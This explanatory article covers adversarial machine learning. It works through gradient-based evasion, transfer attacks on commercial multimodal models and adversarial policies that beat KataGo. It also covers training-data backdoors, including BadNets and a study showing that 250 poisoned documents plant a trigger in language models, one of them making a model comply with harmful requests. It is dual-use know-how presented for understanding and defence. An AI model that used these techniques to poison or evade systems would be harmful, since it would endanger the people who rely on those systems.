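# How neural networks can be deliberately misled, and why their weaknesses are harder to see than software bugs

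## Trained networks, written programs and what counts as a vulnerability

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training on examples, whereas conventional software follows instructions that people wrote. Networks recognise faces and road signs, sort email and, as large language models, write text and operate other programs. Attackers can deliberately mislead them. Stickers on a stop sign have caused an image classifier to report a different sign, and a sentence planted in a web page can redirect a language model asked to summarise the page. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Early work dealt with spam filters, which researchers learned to evade in 2004, and the field grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that the same kind of attack worked on deep neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev,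 Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

These failures usually don't come from a faulty line of code. The reason is easiest to see in a network small enough to compute by hand.

### How a network computes and learns

Take two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, say the brightness of two patches of a picture on a scale from 0 to 1. Two intermediate units combine them, and the output $s$ combines the units:

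$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ -x_1 + 3x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2$$

The multipliers are the weights: 2, −1, −1 and 3 in the first layer, 1 and −1 in the second. The max turns negative values into zero, and without it the network would be a single weighted sum. An output above 0.5 means "yes, a stop sign". For the input (0.5, 0.2), the units equal 0.8 and 0.1, so the output is 0.7 and the answer is yes.

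Training adjusts the weights. Suppose the training data give 1 as the correct output for this input. A loss function measures the error, here the squared difference, (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The gradient lists the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. For the two second-layer weights it is −0.48 and −0.06, so raising either weight lowers the error, and raising the first lowers it eight times as fast. Gradient descent changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the two weights become 1.048 and −0.994, the output rises to 0.739 and the loss falls to 0.068. A real training run adjusts every weight at once, averages the loss over many examples and repeats the step many times.

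People write the code that does a neural network's arithmetic, and they choose the data, the loss and the step size. Training then produces the weights, so nobody decides that a particular weight should be 1.048.

A language model works on the same principle at a far larger scale. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. During training, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Developers train the model first on huge amounts of internet text, then on smaller, better sets of example answers and human preferences.

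### A conventional bug

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, began spreading across the Internet and reached thousands of computers. Spafford analysed it within weeks in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988). One way it entered machines was through `fingerd`, a small Unix server that answered queries about who had an account or was logged in. The server's specification, the statement of what it must do, is short: read one line from the network, look up the user, and send back the result. Any programmer would also accept an unwritten requirement that a request must not overwrite the rest of the program's memory.

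The server set aside 512 bytes for the incoming line and filled them with a standard routine, `gets`, that never checks how much it is copying. DOVES (1998), a vulnerability database at the University of California, Davis, gives the faulty call and its replacement:

```
gets(line);                         /* faulty  */
fgets(line, sizeof(line), stdin);   /* patched */
```

The worm sent a line of 536 bytes. *Insecure hardware*, a November 1988 post, describes the line as 400 bytes of padding, some machine code, more filler and, at the end, a forged record of where the program should go when it finished. The last 24 bytes did not fit in the buffer and overwrote the genuine record, so when `fingerd` finished, it jumped back into its own input and ran the attacker's code.

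The patch gives the routine a maximum length, so the program stops reading at the end of the buffer. This prevents this overflow for every possible input, including those nobody has tried. The fault was also easy to search for. According to Spafford, a group at Berkeley searched the system's servers for the same call and found it in only two.

This is an unusually clear case in software security. Even so, the length-limited routines still fail when a programmer miscalculates the length, as MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public list of weakness types, warns. CISA's *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency and the FBI, calls such overflows "unforgivable defects" because manufacturers keep shipping them decades after the remedies became known. Programming languages that manage memory automatically prevent the error, and testing tools catch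 many instances but not all.

The worm's second way in was a debugging option in the mail program `sendmail` that worked as its programmers intended. The option let testers supply commands where the recipient's address should go. Many vendors and administrators left it on because `sendmail` was so hard to configure.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Cases like `sendmail` don't fit well with the idea that a vulnerability is an error in code. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of security flaws, uses a wider definition. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines the term as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a system's explicit or implicit security policy, meaning the rules, written or not, about what people may do with the system. A vulnerability can result from software defects, design decisions, configuration, unexpected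 interactions between systems, or changes in a system's surroundings.

By that definition, a network is vulnerable if an attacker can get it to break a rule its owner relies on, even if every weight is exactly what the training procedure should have produced. What counts as a vulnerability also depends on the surroundings. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, point out that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before there were aeroplanes. Similarly, image classifiers had no vulnerability to stickers on stop signs until somebody used the classifiers in self-driving cars.

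Spring and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which a vulnerability can lie. At the configuration level, the software is sound but badly set up, for instance by letting any user change a directory of system programs. The implementation level is the code of a particular product, and `gets(line)` is a flaw at this level. A protocol is an agreed way for devices to exchange messages, such as Bluetooth, and a flaw in a protocol affects every product that follows it. Algorithms are the level above protocols. In 2008 researchers showed practical ways to make two different files produce the same fingerprint under the MD5 algorithm, and this flaw affected everything that relied on MD5 for security.

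Machine-learning software has implementation bugs like any other software. TensorFlow, a widely used library for building and running networks, has had buffer overflows, and at least one received a CVE identifier, the standard catalogue number for a publicly known flaw. Spring and colleagues see no difficulty in handling these bugs by the usual procedures, in which someone finds the faulty line, fixes it and releases a new version.

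Fixing every bug in the library would not remove a weakness in what the network learned. If the weights stay the same, the stickers will still work. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction, leaving attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity and limiting adversarial machine learning to attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of the models.

Of the four levels, Spring and colleagues place learned weaknesses mainly at the level of the algorithm, because the same training method tends to produce the same kind of weakness in any product that uses it. They also consider treating each trained model as a product with its own flaws. Neither option fits perfectly. Users of MD5 could switch to a stronger algorithm that did the same job, but Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody knew in principle how to prevent the attacks on machine learning.

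### Routes, access and budget

The most direct route for an attacker is the input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong, although its true meaning is unchanged. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. This is plausible because developers gather training text and images from all over the internet. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the expired or unguarded web domains on a dataset's list and replace what they serve. Some attacks need both routes. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so the attacker must plant the behaviour during training and present the trigger later.

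Language models can also be misled by text that contains instructions. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document it consults as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these systems' security problems to this lack of separation between instructions and data, which they liken to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that the model processes, and the model follows that text as an instruction.

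Attackers also differ in what they can see. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can compute anything the owner could. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and look at the outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Black-box attacks are more realistic, and Vassilev and colleagues defend studying white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet. The distinction is not always firm. Spring and colleagues mention special cases in which attackers using only well-chosen queries rebuilt a model almost exactly, down to the precision of the machine's arithmetic.

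The last thing to specify is the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input under a stated measure of size. One common measure is the biggest change to any single input number. If ε is 0.1 under this measure, the attacker of the two-patch network may make each patch lighter or darker by at most 0.1. Another measure is the straight-line distance between the original input and the altered one.

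The budget substitutes for a specification that researchers don't have. By definition, an adversarial example must keep the true meaning of the original, but no formula determines whether a picture shows a stop sign. With `fingerd`, one could compare the length of a line with the number 512. For images, researchers instead keep the change so small that no person would change their mind about the content.

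Spring and colleagues doubt that this describes real attackers well. Someone who can write to a file can usually change all of it, so they have little reason to stop at ε. Spring and colleagues grant that small budgets make the mathematics manageable and help researchers understand the basic properties of these systems. A failure within a tiny budget therefore seems to be strong evidence about the model but weak evidence about what criminals will do.

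### Average case and worst case

Training and attack pull on different quantities. Write $f_w(x)$ for the output of a network with weights $w$, $t$ for the correct answer and $\ell$ for the loss. Training looks for weights that make the first expression below small. The attacker takes the weights as they are and looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss in the second one as large as possible:

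$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, t_i\big) \qquad\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

The first is an average over typical data and the second is a maximum over everything the attacker may do to one input. A low value of the first puts hardly any limit on the second. The small network shows as much. After its training step it answers yes to (0.5, 0.2) with an output of 0.739. There are four ways of changing both inputs by the full budget of 0.1:

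| Change to $x_1$ | Change to $x_2$ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 1.15 | yes |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.73 | yes |
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.65 | yes |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.03 | no |

A tester who picked one of these changes at random would see the right answer three times out of four. An attacker picks the change that gives the wrong answer, and with white-box access can find it without searching, because the gradient can be taken with respect to the inputs as well as the weights. The training step improved the output at the original point but barely changed the output for that altered input. Ordinary test data would not reveal the error either, because developers usually measure accuracy on examples from the same source as the training data, and those examples rarely contain changes chosen to cause harm.

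Adversarial training, the training of a model on attacked inputs with their correct answers, tries to bring the second expression into the first.

Written programs can fail in the same way. `fingerd` worked perfectly on typical data, since nobody has a user name of 500 letters, and failed on the one kind of input that an attacker would think of. But administrators could follow the instructions in DOVES to connect to the server and type more than 528 characters, and anyone with the source code could find the responsible call at line 40. In the toy network, nothing in the six weights shows that (0.4, 0.3) is the input to test, and no single weight is at fault. A tester can still try all four corners of the budget when there are only two inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 input numbers, so its budget has 2^150,528 corners.

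## Attack experiments: how small input changes mislead a network

Attackers can use the model's own calculations, or those of a rough copy of the model, to work out whether to raise or lower each input number. They therefore don't need to try all 2^150,528 combinations one by one, which would be impossible.

### Spam filters and malware detectors

A simple learned spam filter gives every word a weight and blocks an email if the total weight of its words is too high. Spammers misspelled the words that counted against them and padded their messages with words common in ordinary mail. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) report that Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, got spam past such filters with a few well-chosen changes that left it readable. In 2005 spammers began putting their text into attached images. Filter makers responded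 with software that reads text in images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise.

Guessing good and bad words works when each word has its own weight, but less well when a classifier combines its inputs in complicated ways. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, instead used the gradient, which gives the direction of change that lowers a detector's score fastest. The main targets were detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted how often each of about 100 PDF keywords appeared in a file. The attack starts from a malicious file and repeatedly changes the counts in that direction. Deleting an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues only let the attack increase the counts. A linear detector, which adds up weighted counts much as the spam filter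 does, missed almost all the malicious files after the attack added 5 to 10 keywords.

The neural networks in this experiment at first seemed much more secure. Their output hardly changed in the region where most malicious files lay, so the gradient there was close to zero and the attack had no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the attack that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, and many more files evaded detection. A failed attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, since these networks had seemed secure only because the first attack was weak.

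### Images that look unchanged

A PDF with extra keywords is a different file, even if it does the same harm. The discovery that made the subject famous was that image classifiers fail on changes people can hardly see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set it up as a minimisation problem. Given an image $x$ with pixel values from 0 to 1, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$ of the attacker's choice, find the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

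$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of input values and $\|r\|_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two images. Because solving this exactly is hard, Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until they found a small change that made the network give that label.

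"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported an adversarial example for every sample tried, on every network studied. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

Their comparison with random noise is more informative about testing. It used 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. One network with two hidden layers misclassified only 1.54% of ordinary test digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet classification was still right 51% of the time. Deliberately chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Someone who had tested the classifier on clean and noisy digits would have had good reason to call it robust, although chosen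 changes about a sixteenth as large as the noise could fool it every time.

To check whether each network has its own random blind spots, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They made adversarial examples for a network trained only on the first half and tried them on a network trained only on the second. This tests transfer, the success of an adversarial example against a model other than the one it was made for.

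The smallest changes that fooled the original network rarely fooled the second, which got 5.9% of the examples wrong, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. But when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network got 43% wrong, against 2.7% for noise. With the enlarged changes, a network with a different layout, trained on the same half of the data as the original, got 98% wrong. At least part of the weakness therefore comes from something the networks share, and attacking an unseen network takes larger changes than attacking one whose weights are known.

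### Following the gradient

The minimisation was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a shortcut that needs only one gradient calculation. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is approximately a sum with one term per input:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with input $i$. The attacker may choose each $\delta_i$ anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and is as big as the budget allows, so the best choice is

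$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x)\big)$$

and the loss rises by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. This is the fast gradient sign method. In the two-patch network from the previous section, the gradient of the loss at (0.5, 0.2) is −1.61 for the first patch and 2.10 for the second. The method therefore darkens the first patch by 0.1 and lightens the second by 0.1. That gives (0.4, 0.3), the one corner of the four where the network answers no, and the attacker never has to try the others.

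The shortcut works on real networks. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image file can record, to change the label that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, gave a photograph. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, one type of network got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This budget is much larger, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people read the altered ones easily. Because the network's confidence was so high, an operator could not have caught the errors by discarding low-confidence answers.

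A single step relies on the loss changing in a nearly straight line across the whole budget. In a deep network the intermediate units switch on and off along the way, and the best direction can change. The usual remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x^{k})\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to that limit. It also keeps every pixel within the range allowed for an image. This method is called projected gradient descent. It counts as descent even though the loss goes up, because raising the loss lowers its negative. Biggio and colleagues had already used the same stepping and projecting on their PDF files.

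### Why random testing misses the weakness

The size of the gap between chosen and random changes follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model computes a single weighted sum of the 150,528 input numbers of a colour picture, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Let the attacker change each number by at most 0.007. If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up:

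$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.007 \approx 10.5$$

If a coin toss decides each sign, the contributions mostly cancel. A sum of $n$ random terms of equal size typically grows with the square root of $n$:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times 0.007 \approx 0.03$$

Both patterns change every pixel by the same amount, but the aligned one moves the output 388 times as far. No realistic amount of random testing would find a pattern that comes close to it, because the chance that a pattern chosen by coin tosses moves the output by even 1 is below one in $10^{294}$.

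The gap also widens with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that as a picture gets bigger, the limit on each pixel stays the same while the total effect of an aligned change keeps growing. Real networks are not single weighted sums, and the experiments on causes address how far this argument explains their weakness. But the argument does predict the direction of the effect that Szegedy and colleagues saw with their digits.

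Training on noise fails for a similar reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random changes to every pixel, up to the same ε that the attacker would use. One got 86.2% of the attacked digits wrong and the other 90.4%, about the same as the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random changes usually have almost no effect on the output, so the networks had seen hardly any difficult examples. Training on attacked digits reduced the errors far more but did not eliminate them.

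Lines of random length would soon have crashed `fingerd`, but some conventional bugs are harder to trigger. If a program fails only on one particular 64-bit number, no practical amount of random testing will find the bug either, although someone reading the code can find the comparison with that number. The owner of a network can't find its weakness by reading the weights, but can use the gradient attack to find a failing input almost at once. A successful attack doesn't give the owner a list of all the other inputs that fail.

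### Attacks without the weights

So far the attacker has had the model's weights, except in the transfer tests. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) groups attacks that work without them by what the attacker can observe: those that use the model's numerical scores, those that use only its final decisions, and those that use a substitute model.

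If the service returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing inside the network. In the two-patch network, raising the first patch from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the output from 0.739 to 0.770, so the slope is about 3.1. One more query gives the slope for the second patch. At one query per input value, a colour picture would need 150,528 extra queries for one gradient, so practical attacks change many pixels together and accept a rough estimate. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original in small steps, checking each time that the label stays wrong. Either way, the queries take time and may cost money, and an operator may notice them.

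Transfer attacks need few or no queries to the target. The attacker builds or downloads a substitute model, called a surrogate, uses full access to its weights to find an input that misleads it, and then sends that input to the real target. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on just 100 PDF files, labelled with the target's answers, and evaded the target almost as often as they did with full knowledge of it. The surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate. In the weighted-sum example, an attacker who gets 55% of the signs right, instead of the 50% expected from guessing, moves the output by about 1, more than thirty times the typical effect of random signs.

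The strongest recent results concern multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text. Many of these models first pass a picture through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers describing its content. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five public encoders as surrogates. They altered a source picture until the encoders gave it nearly the same description as an unrelated target picture. Each pixel value could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the attack took 300 steps of size 1 within that limit. They also varied the brightness and colour balance during the attack so that the result would depend less on the quirks of any one encoder.

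In August 2026 they sent 1,000 such pictures to each of five commercial models and asked for a short description. Gemini 3.7 Flash described something close to the target picture in 81% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 76%, and three versions of GPT-5.6 in 56 to 61%. This is harder than causing just any mistake, because the attacker had to make the models describe content chosen in advance, without access to their weights. Current models still have the weakness that Szegedy and colleagues found in small digit classifiers more than a decade ago.

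The percentages need some care, because a free-form description is not simply right or wrong. Jia and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, rate the similarity between the description of the altered picture and that of the target, and counted 0.5 or more as a success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, set the bar at 0.3 for a similar attack and then showed what happens when it rises:

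| Similarity needed | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

The lenient bar is defensible. Three people judged 300 of the answers without knowing the automatic verdict, and their majority agreed with it in 93.7% of cases. But many successes are evidently loose matches. With a bar of 0.9, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded on only about 3 to 15% of pictures, depending on the commercial model. An attacker can get a model to describe roughly the intended wrong scene much more easily than they can control the details.

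The size of the allowed change matters just as much. When it was reduced from 16 brightness steps to 8, the success rate of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack fell from 97% to 82% on GPT-5 and from 85% to 46% on Gemini, and it was at most 5% on Claude. At 4 steps, the rates were 26% on GPT-5, 11% on Gemini and 1% on Claude. Goodfellow's photograph needed a change of about one step, but that attack had access to the network's weights.

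Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also measured how much querying the target model adds to a transfer attack. In one version, they covered parts of each picture with a grey square and used the target model's outputs to decide where to concentrate the changes, which took 121 queries per picture. In the other, they ran the same queries on a public model and did not use the target until the final test. Querying the target raised the success rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points, so limiting the number of queries would have done little to stop this attacker.

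Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. An earlier method, M-Attack, fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 42.5% of pictures in the tests of Jia and colleagues, but on 9% in those of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, who used the same pixel budget and a more lenient standard for success. The two groups used different surrogates, which may account for some of the gap. Neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Newer models aren't consistently harder or easier to fool. Jia and colleagues had less success against Claude Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, but slightly more against Gemini 3.7 Flash than against 3.5 Flash. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models harder to fool than small GPT-4.1 models. The attacks have improved a great deal. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the best older method that Jia and colleagues tried succeeded on 25% of pictures, and their own succeeded on 56%.

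### A superhuman player that loses to a bad one

A possible objection to all of these experiments is that the models are not good enough yet, and that a system far better than people at its task might have no such gaps. The board game Go is a good place to test this because programs have been well beyond the best humans for years. Two players take turns placing stones and can capture groups by surrounding them. The attacker can only make legal moves and the rules decide who wins, so there is no question of whether an altered input keeps its meaning.

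In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. It combines a network with a search through possible future positions, and it plays better when the search makes more "visits" to them. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

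The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass and end the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a handwritten rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. The rule was much like an ordinary software patch, and it worked because someone could state the dangerous condition exactly.

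They then trained another adversary against the patched program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. In a typical loss, the program estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger just one move before the capture.

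The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it loses to human amateurs. KataGo's strong average play had not revealed this weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited it. Self-play had not exposed the weakness either, presumably because an opponent that shares it rarely attacks it.

Humans can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

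KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the retrained program at all but the lowest search settings. After further training, however, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the developer's extra training. Another was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. They trained new adversaries against each:

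| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with extra training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with extra training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All five adversaries won with some version of the ring. Another adversary used an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. It beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits.

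The defences made attacks harder and increased the computation they needed. Each defence reliably beat the attacks it had trained against, and the separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games once the defended program had 4,096 visits. But the defended programs learned to handle particular rings, while a human beginner can recognise rings in general once someone explains the idea. The developer knew what the flaw looked like and could produce any number of examples of it, which is more than most maintainers of conventional software get in a bug report, but he had no ready-made replacement like `fgets` that would remove it.

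### What the attacker needs outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments give the attacker an ability that a real attacker may lack. In the picture attacks, this is control over exact pixel values. Someone who uploads a file has that control, but someone who puts an object in front of a camera does not, because distance, lighting and the camera all alter the picture. Physical attacks therefore need separate evidence, as do attacks on deployed assistants. In the multimodal tests, the models only had to describe the picture. The tests did not measure whether a wrong description would lead an application to do something harmful, which depends on what else the application checks.

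The term "black-box" can also make attackers seem more ignorant than they are. Biggio and Roli dispute the claim that some attacks need no knowledge of the target. An attacker always knows roughly what the system is for, and hence what sort of data its developers trained it on, and must also know which kinds of change could affect it. For instance, adding code that never runs to a malicious program does nothing against a detector that watches how the program behaves. Everybody knows that the inputs to an image classifier are pixels. An outsider might not know what inputs a bank's fraud detector uses, so successful attacks on image classifiers are little evidence of how hard it would be to attack one.

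Wang and colleagues raise a related problem with a rival attack on KataGo, in which other researchers made the program play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board. In the game record, KataGo then appeared to have chosen a poor move itself. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could make an opponent play a particular move could simply make it resign.

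## Training experiments: how tampered data plants hidden behaviour

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data, or who trains the model, can plant a weakness and choose in advance what triggers it, while an attacker who can only change the model's inputs has to find an existing weakness.

### How a trigger becomes a backdoor

Training a large image classifier takes a lot of computing power, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a trained network. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, tested what a dishonest supplier could do. They copied some training pictures of handwritten digits, lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy and gave the copies wrong labels. A 0 with the bright pixel got the label 1, a 1 got the label 2, and so on. They then trained an ordinary network on both the originals and the copies.

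The two-patch network from the first section shows why this works. Give it a third input, $x_3$, for a corner of the picture that is always dark (0) in ordinary pictures and bright (1) when the trigger is present:

$$s = h_1 - h_2 + c\,x_3$$

Suppose the new weight $c$ starts at 0 and the other weights stay fixed. The poisoned copy of the stop-sign picture (0.5, 0.2) has $x_3 = 1$ and the false label 0. Its output is initially 0.7, so the gradient for $c$ is 2 × 0.7 × 1 = 1.4, and a step of size 0.1 moves $c$ to −0.14. A second step moves it to −0.252. The output for the poisoned picture is then 0.448, which is below 0.5 and so counts as a no.

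In a clean picture $x_3$ is 0, so $c\,x_3$ is zero whatever the value of $c$. Changing $c$ therefore doesn't affect the output, and no test on clean pictures can reveal the change. The gradient for $c$ is also zero on clean pictures, so further training on them would leave $c$ unchanged. The poisoned copies also change the other weights during training, but the clean pictures move those weights back towards values that give the right answers.

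Training can produce something close to a weight reserved for a trigger, although real networks aren't built with one. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed only to recognise the trigger. The tampered networks had an average error of 0.48% on clean test digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data. When the bright pixel was present, they gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time.

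The same method worked on photographs of US traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on signs without the square was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on untampered data. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

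Tampering sometimes does lower accuracy on clean images. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, although the average over all signs fell only to 87.1%. A buyer with an untampered network for comparison might have noticed the drop, but someone who outsources training usually doesn't have one.

Gu and colleagues then retrained the US network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user might. The new network got 74.9% of clean signs right and 61.6% of signs with the trigger, so the backdoor survived in a much weaker form. It survived partly because they followed the common practice of retraining only the last layers, and the neurons that detected the trigger were in the earlier ones.

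### How many documents a language model needs

The supplier in BadNets controlled the whole training process, but someone who posts pages on the web hoping that a developer will collect them controls very little of it. Earlier researchers assumed that such an attacker needed a fixed share of a language model's training data, for instance 0.1%. That would make large models harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

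Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. Each combination was trained three times, for a total of 72 models.

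The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

To test whether the attack worked, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Random text has a very high perplexity because each token is improbable. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

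With 100 documents the attack failed at every size, and with 250 it succeeded at every size. In Anthropic's account of the study, the final rise with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the larger ones. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. As a share of the training data for the smallest and the largest model, that is

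$$\frac{420{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0035\% \qquad\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The attack still worked when the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20. If it had required 0.1% of the largest training set, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 such documents.

Clean text may dilute the poison so little partly because, as in the toy network, text without the trigger hardly affects what the model does when the trigger appears. But Souly and colleagues found that long training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor in a real model, one that made it switch from English to German. When they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset), the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they planted a trigger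 that made the model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

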